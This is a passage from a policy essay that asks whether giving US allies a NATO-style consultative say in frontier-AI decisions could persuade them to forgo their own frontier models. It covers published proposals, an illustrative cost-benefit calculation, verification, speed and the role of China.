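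The second principle would give allies better information. If the compact had been in force, Germany or Japan might have expected to hear routinely about the cryptographic weaknesses, although governments would surely insist on an exception for such secrets. The third could make testing access more dependable, especially for countries without an institute like Britain's. Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's help. None of the four principles would give a government a hearing before an American company trains or releases a model, or before Washington restricts one.

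The compact also extends beyond allies, since the G20 includes China and Russia as well as all six capable allies. This could make an agreement more valuable, because Chinese developers are also building frontier models. But the United States is unlikely to share sensitive details of its models in a group that includes its main rival. The Nuclear Planning Group could discuss American weapons frankly because the Soviet Union was not a member.

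Agreement will be difficult to reach. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. Another obstacle is that the American administration prefers working with companies to regulating them. Burnham has nevertheless put the compact ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), while parliament presses for stronger oversight at home. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

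## Whether a say in frontier-AI decisions could buy restraint

Under the Manchester Compact, every G20 government would be asked to accept the same principles. McNamara's committee was a narrower deal that let a few allies hear and question American plans, which he hoped would make them lose interest in owning nuclear weapons. A similar deal on AI would have to be just as specific about what an ally gives up and what it gets.

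### The exchange

An ally could make any of three promises. It could agree not to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, which would leave it free to build smaller models and adapt American ones. It could agree not to release the weights of a powerful model, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's permission. Or it could agree not to race ahead while American companies were slowing down.

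The third promise became a practical question in the autumn of 2026. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A competitor cannot do much with six weeks, but a longer pause would tempt an ally with its own half-built programme to use the time.

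In return, Washington or an American company would consult the ally before taking certain decisions and give it enough information to offer useful advice. The ally would not get a vote, nor necessarily access to the models, which is a separate favour and the one that governments have mostly talked about. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). Over a closed lunch at the same summit, Amodei and Hassabis called for an American-led coalition to shape international rules, and Altman called for an international testing forum. According to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), nobody made a binding commitment.

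### Proposals and their critics

Most published proposals would pay countries for restraint with money, technology or protection. A hearing on American decisions hardly figures in them.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, make the argument closest to this exchange. If other countries believe a leading country's promise to share some of its AI profits and useful technology, they may do better by cutting their own AI spending and taking the share than by entering a risky race. The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds that such payments could protect the American lead, which might let American developers slow down for safety work. It also describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a plan in which a coalition of states would regulate AI at home, agree not to spread dangerous capabilities, and share benefits to make up for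 the burden.

Dennis and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. The leading country might break its promise and leave the others more dependent than before. Conditions such as a ban on building competing models could stop a country from ever developing its own abilities, and this exchange would require such a ban. In some formal models of AI competition, sharing technology can also backfire, because a country that has almost caught up may enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Consultation carries less of this risk, provided that the Americans disclose what their models can do but not how they made them.

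Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier AI models together in one very large project. Countries without certified regulation of frontier AI would be unable to import advanced chips. This proposal resembles the Multilateral Force more than the Nuclear Planning Group, because allies would own part of the hardware, as Bonn had once hoped to. They would probably also face the dispute that defeated the joint fleet, over who could veto its use.

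In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips, coordinate regulation and defend each other with AI. Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs". This is meant to reassure allies, but it also means they would have no authority over American decisions.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) objects to the idea of a closed group. Ryan argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten members and non-members alike, and that a coalition can neither inspect outsiders nor expect them to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan admits that inspection is hard even in an open body, since talks on checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The objection is strong against a coalition that claims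 to govern AI for the world, but weaker against a committee meant only to keep a few allies from building frontier models, because that committee would not need to inspect China to succeed.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* comes closest to offering states a say. It proposes an international organisation to promote safe uses of AI, which would give every signatory "an important stake in setting the speed of advancement at the frontier". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes limits on training, verified by tracking AI chips. By contrast, in its 2025 version, the United States and China are the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and other states with enough power or leverage may join later. Most American allies would be keeping to limits set by two other governments. Scher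 and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Other writers propose that allies put pressure on Washington. Much of this literature is about "middle powers". Scholars define the term differently, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains, but it usually includes all six capable allies. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI with outsiders and punish dangerous research with sanctions that could end in complete economic isolation. The paper describes the alternative as a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country sides with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. An ally that accepted consultation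 would be making a similar bet, but with more information.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that middle powers should spend their effort on global governance, and has argued in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that they should turn to national interests instead. In a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he recommends that allies build data centres for American companies and demand in return that any model sold in the United States also be sold to them. If that fails, he sees a frontier model of their own as the only true hedge. He estimates it would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus some $100 billion for every six months of delay, and thinks it probably won't happen.

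In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, the blogger guywj suggests a less demanding first step. Allies would pool the parts of the AI supply chain they control, such as South Korean memory chips and Japanese chipmaking equipment, and use them to bargain for access. guywj admits that the best test so far is discouraging. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, yet this gave the Netherlands almost no leverage over Washington, which could apply pressure through security, finance and trade.

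An ally that gives up its frontier AI programme also gives up one of Washington's reasons to consult it. Washington offered Bonn a committee in 1965 largely because Bonn wanted a share in the weapons. West Germany kept its influence after dropping that demand because NATO still needed its army and territory. An ally without a frontier AI programme would need an equally durable source of influence, such as data centres or chip machinery. Its help with export controls could also give it influence, since MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* describes that help as necessary to the American effort.

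### An AI planning group on the 1966 pattern

What follows is a sketch of how such a body might look. No government has proposed it.

| | Nuclear planning, 1966–68 | AI planning group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Four permanent, three rotating | The United States, the six capable allies and one rotating member |
| Parent body | Open to every NATO member | Open to every interested ally |
| Disclosures | Numbers, types and locations of warheads | Planned large training runs, test results and serious incidents |
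| Main subjects | When and how to use nuclear weapons | When to delay, release or restrict a model |
| Special weight | Host countries and providers of warheads or launchers | Data-centre hosts, the developer's home country and those most exposed |
| Power | To recommend | To recommend |

The United States and the six capable allies would fill seven seats, the size of the first Nuclear Planning Group. An eighth seat could rotate among countries with something else to contribute. The Dutch, who lost the draw in 1965, would have a better case this time because of ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips. In 1965 the Americans thought ten ministers were too many for a frank talk about secrets, so the group could not grow much beyond eight.

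A body that gave allies a say in frontier-AI decisions could not easily be a NATO committee, since Japan and South Korea are not members. NATO has also been wary of the subject. Before the alliance's Ankara summit in July 2026, The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reported a former head of NATO cyber policy as saying that allies avoid formally discussing topics on which they lack consensus.

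A likelier parent body is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Washington may leave allies little choice. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, obtained by Reuters in August, which says that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. It was probably aimed at a rival Chinese organisation, but its wording is broad enough to cover a club of American allies.

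Ministers would meet perhaps twice a year, so their staff would do most of the work. Hughes records that in 1966 the members' ambassadors to NATO stood in for the ministers between meetings. Today, according to NATO, a Staff Group drawn from the national delegations does the detailed work, while the High Level Group brings together policy directors from the capitals under an American chairman. An AI group could copy both levels. Its staff would need security clearances and enough technical skill to question a test result, so they might well come from bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute. They would also need permission to report to their governments, which West Germany complained in 1966 that officers on NATO's planning staffs did not have.

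The disclosures could start with what testing institutes might already exchange. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers safety standards, methods of assessing risk and the evidence behind them, and argues that sharing these would spare companies conflicting demands from governments and make it harder for developers to move to wherever the rules are weakest. A planning group would need more, above all advance notice of large training runs and of any restriction that Washington was considering. It would not need model weights or training methods. The figures on the nuclear forces that McNamara gave the ministers in 1965 were enough to start an argument about the stockpile.

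Hughes listed three subjects for the permanent nuclear group: plans for using the weapons, better machinery for consultation, and new or modernised weapons. Ministers could discuss similar subjects for AI, such as which test results should delay a release and which organisations should get a model early to repair their own systems. They could also discuss how long a developer should wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei has suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days. The most urgent study would cover emergency restrictions like the order of June 2026, and how much notice allies should get.

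Special weight would be harder to copy. NATO's formula of 1968 depended largely on territory, which anyone could check on a map. It is just as easy to check which countries host a data centre, but harder to check which bear the risk, because a dangerous model could harm people anywhere and every member could claim to be exposed. The group would need a narrower test. Suppose Washington wanted to withdraw a model that ran partly in Canadian data centres and helped to protect British hospitals from hackers. Canada would count as a host, Britain as a country that would lose a service it relied on, and the United States as the developer's home. Japan, which used the model only for office work, could speak, but its views would get no special weight.

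The group could not order a company to stop training a model or to release one, make a company open its records, or prevent the President from cutting off foreign users. Only governments could enforce an ally's promise to hold back. The ministers also could not commit Congress, which might pass a law overriding anything they had agreed. As in NATO, the American representative could listen to seven objections, and Washington could still do what it had already planned.

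### An illustrative calculation

Would such a limited voice be worth a frontier programme? Suppose an ally could put rough values on its choice. Let *q* be the chance that its voice changes an American decision, and *S* the stakes, meaning what the ally gains if the decision changes. Let *T* be the cost of defying Washington, and *N* the net gain from the ally's own programme before any American punishment. The ally holds back if

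*qS* + *T* ≥ *N*.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the condition works. *S* is 100 throughout.

| *q* | *T* | *N* | *qS* + *T* | Does the ally hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 8 | 10 | 10 | Yes, only just |
| 0.01 | 8 | 10 | 9 | No |
| 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 5 | No |
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | Yes |

If the penalty for defiance is 8, the ally needs only a 2% chance of changing a decision to choose restraint. Without the penalty it would need a 10% chance, so even 5% would be too little. In this example, fear of Washington provides most of the ally's reason for restraint, and consultation provides the rest.

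The last row represents a West German bomb in 1966. If Hughes was right that a bomb would have left the country less secure, the net gain from building one was near zero even before counting the American reaction. A country in that position holds back even without a say in nuclear decisions, so consultation was not needed to prevent a West German bomb. This is consistent with the evidence from the dates.

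Consultation changes the outcome only when the ally's own programme is worth more than the cost of defiance, but not much more. If *q* is 0.05 and *T* is 8, *N* must be above 8 and no higher than 13. An ally below that range would have held back without consultation, and one above it will go ahead despite being consulted.

An ally with its own frontier programme might be consulted more, as Britain was with its own bomb, so only the *extra* influence an ally gains by holding back should count towards *q*. If the ally would have a 5% chance of changing a decision as a loyal member of the group and a 3% chance as an independent developer, *q* is 0.02, and the comfortable case in the first row becomes the marginal case in the second.

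Access to American models also affects *N*, since an ally that can rely on them has less to gain from making its own. If reliable access lowered *N* from 10 to 9, even a 1% chance of influence would be enough. The suspension of June 2026 had the opposite effect. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, it spurred allies to discuss their technological future, now that they could no longer take access for granted. If Washington wanted restraint, a dependable promise not to cut off allies might do more than a planning group.

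People who expect AI to be extremely dangerous may put *S* far above 100, which is fair for decisions that could end in catastrophe. If *S* were 1,000, a 1% chance of influence would be worth 10, which would be enough even with no penalty for defiance. But a government that believes AI will be so powerful will probably also put a higher value on having its own, so *N* would rise too.

### Companies and money

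Scholars often look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Some people who use the comparison have doubts about it. MIRI's *The Coalition*, which defends the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, says that none of the best-known analogies, including nuclear non-proliferation, is a satisfactory guide to the whole plan.

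The most obvious difference is that companies own the AI systems. The President controlled American nuclear weapons, so a chancellor who wanted to stop one from being fired only had to persuade him. If a chancellor convinced the President that a training run was too dangerous, the President would still have to persuade a company to stop it, or find a law that allowed the government to do so.

This matters less for release than for training, because the June order showed that Washington can stop a company from serving foreigners overnight. Companies have also begun to ask for government decisions. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that choices about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and belong in democratic processes. (It means mainly American ones.)

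Leicht wants allies to take advantage of AI being privately owned. Companies that had invested heavily in data centres in allied countries would lobby Washington for exemptions whenever it threatened to cut those countries off. Bonn had no such corporate support in the 1960s, since no private company owned the warheads. But wanting to keep foreign customers gives a company little reason to let a foreign minister influence what it trains, so Leicht's method would probably be better at securing access than a say in decisions.

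Unlike nuclear weapons, AI also makes money. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI, and they presumably expect a return. An ally that stayed out of frontier AI would give up a possible industry as well as a source of power. Extra consultation with Washington seems too little to offer in return.

An ally would also have to weigh revenue against cost. Leicht says that a $500 billion allied project would have no clear business case, and that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay for its share. Brookings points out that Chinese developers give away models close to the frontier, which makes it hard to earn back the cost of producing another. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies.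 An ally that promised not to train frontier models could still do that, as long as somebody kept supplying it with them.

For most single countries, then, the net gain from a frontier programme is probably low today, and may be negative. Most would hold back even without a planning group. That could change if the Americans became less reliable. Leicht suggests that treasuries think of a frontier model as they do a warplane, which they buy without expecting it to pay for itself. A government that came to see it that way might ignore the poor commercial case, and a modest say in American decisions might be too little to dissuade it.

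### Checking and speed

Nobody checked West Germany's 1954 promise very carefully, but building a bomb would have required facilities that inspectors know how to look for. Software is easier to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries may not trust each other not to run secret AI projects, and suggests that tracking the location of all AI chips would make a secret data centre much less likely.

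Frontier training is at least hard to conceal at its present scale. Leicht guesses that an allied project would need about three million of Nvidia's advanced chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use only about 27,500 of a newer type, and Brookings could still look that number up. Few companies make such equipment. In the 2025 version of his paper, Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 makers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. Since American companies design most of the chips, Washington would find it easier to check an ally than a rival.

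How well this works depends on which promise the ally made. A limit on large training runs is the easiest to check, though better methods could let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips. A release of weights is easy to see, but because it can't be undone, the violation would be discovered only after the damage was done. Racing during a slowdown is the hardest to detect, because researchers can work on better methods with modest equipment and keep the results secret until the pause ends.

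Detection may also come too late. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that countries that only verify each other's conduct can still break an agreement suddenly, and that fear of this could make the agreement unstable. The fear is greatest between rivals, because an ally that broke the agreement would still depend on American chips and, usually, American troops.

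Speed is a more serious problem. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the order of 12 June came after about 24 hours of tense calls between the company and senior officials. A committee of eight countries would hardly have had time to find out what the flaw was. Amodei was on those calls, so he had the hearing an ally would want, and he had far more technical knowledge than an ally would, but officials were reportedly "unmoved" by his arguments.

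The Nuclear Planning Group dealt with this by writing guidelines in peacetime, and the same method could work here. If ministers had already agreed what kind of flaw justifies a worldwide suspension and whether to exempt allied hospitals and banks, officials in a hurry would have had guidelines to follow. Many AI decisions also allow more time than the June order did. A large training run takes months to prepare and carry out, and the government's review of a finished model can take weeks.

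But even guidelines take time. Nearly two years passed between McNamara's proposal and the first meeting of the Nuclear Planning Group, and the guidelines on first use took more than two years after that. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the best American models are only about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. An AI group moving at NATO's pace would first meet after the leading models had been replaced several times. To keep up, the group would have to start with rough rules and revise them often.

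American policy can also change before allies have finished reacting to it. The Commerce Department lifted the June restrictions in less than three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the reversal as evidence of a volatile approach. There is no public evidence that an ally's argument led to it, though an optimist could still take it as a sign that American decisions are open to argument.

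### Protection and rivals

When West Germany accepted a seat on the Nuclear Planning Group, American soldiers and nuclear weapons were protecting it from the Soviet Union, and the seat was a small addition to that protection. An AI planning group would come with no comparable protection. No American government has promised to defend an ally's networks with the best American models, or to keep supplying those models in an emergency.

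Amodei's coalition comes closest, since its members would defend each other with AI and share chips, cyber defences and intelligence. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues had already urged the United States to work on a common defence with its allies in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024). But according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Trump administration now judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race.

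All six capable allies still have an American military guarantee, and Washington could use it to make defiance riskier. Leicht expects the United States to answer an allied frontier project with tariffs, less intelligence sharing and pressure on European security, and thinks it might also withhold chips and the American coding tools that such a project would depend on at first. Brookings expects much the same. These threats might well keep an ally from building, but they would also give it more reason to want to, because a country that has just been threatened over AI will be less willing to rely on American AI. It could also turn to Chinese models, though few allies would want to use them to run a power grid.

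China is also why an ally might think its restraint pointless. If Germany or Japan stops training large models, Chinese companies will carry on. A promise not to release weights would not protect anyone from an equally dangerous model that a Chinese developer had already published.

West Germans could have said something similar in 1966, since the Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons whatever Bonn did. But American weapons balanced the Soviet ones, so a West German bomb would have added little. An ally could now reason that American developers are ahead of China and that its own programme would make no difference to the outcome. That reasoning holds while the Americans keep advancing, but it is much weaker during a slowdown, when the ally would be asked to hold back while the United States gave up part of its lead. Leicht argues that even a slowdown applied equally to everyone would favour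 China, because the United States has bet more heavily on advanced AI.

Moscow also wanted West German restraint badly enough to accept the Nuclear Planning Group in exchange for it, and both superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Beijing has no obvious interest in whether Germany or Japan trains a frontier model. It might even welcome an allied project that divided the Western effort and used up chips that American companies wanted. Without pressure from China, an American offer of consultation would have to be more persuasive on its own than it was in the 1960s. It would be most persuasive if China had agreed to slow down too, because an ally that held back would then lose less ground to everyone else.
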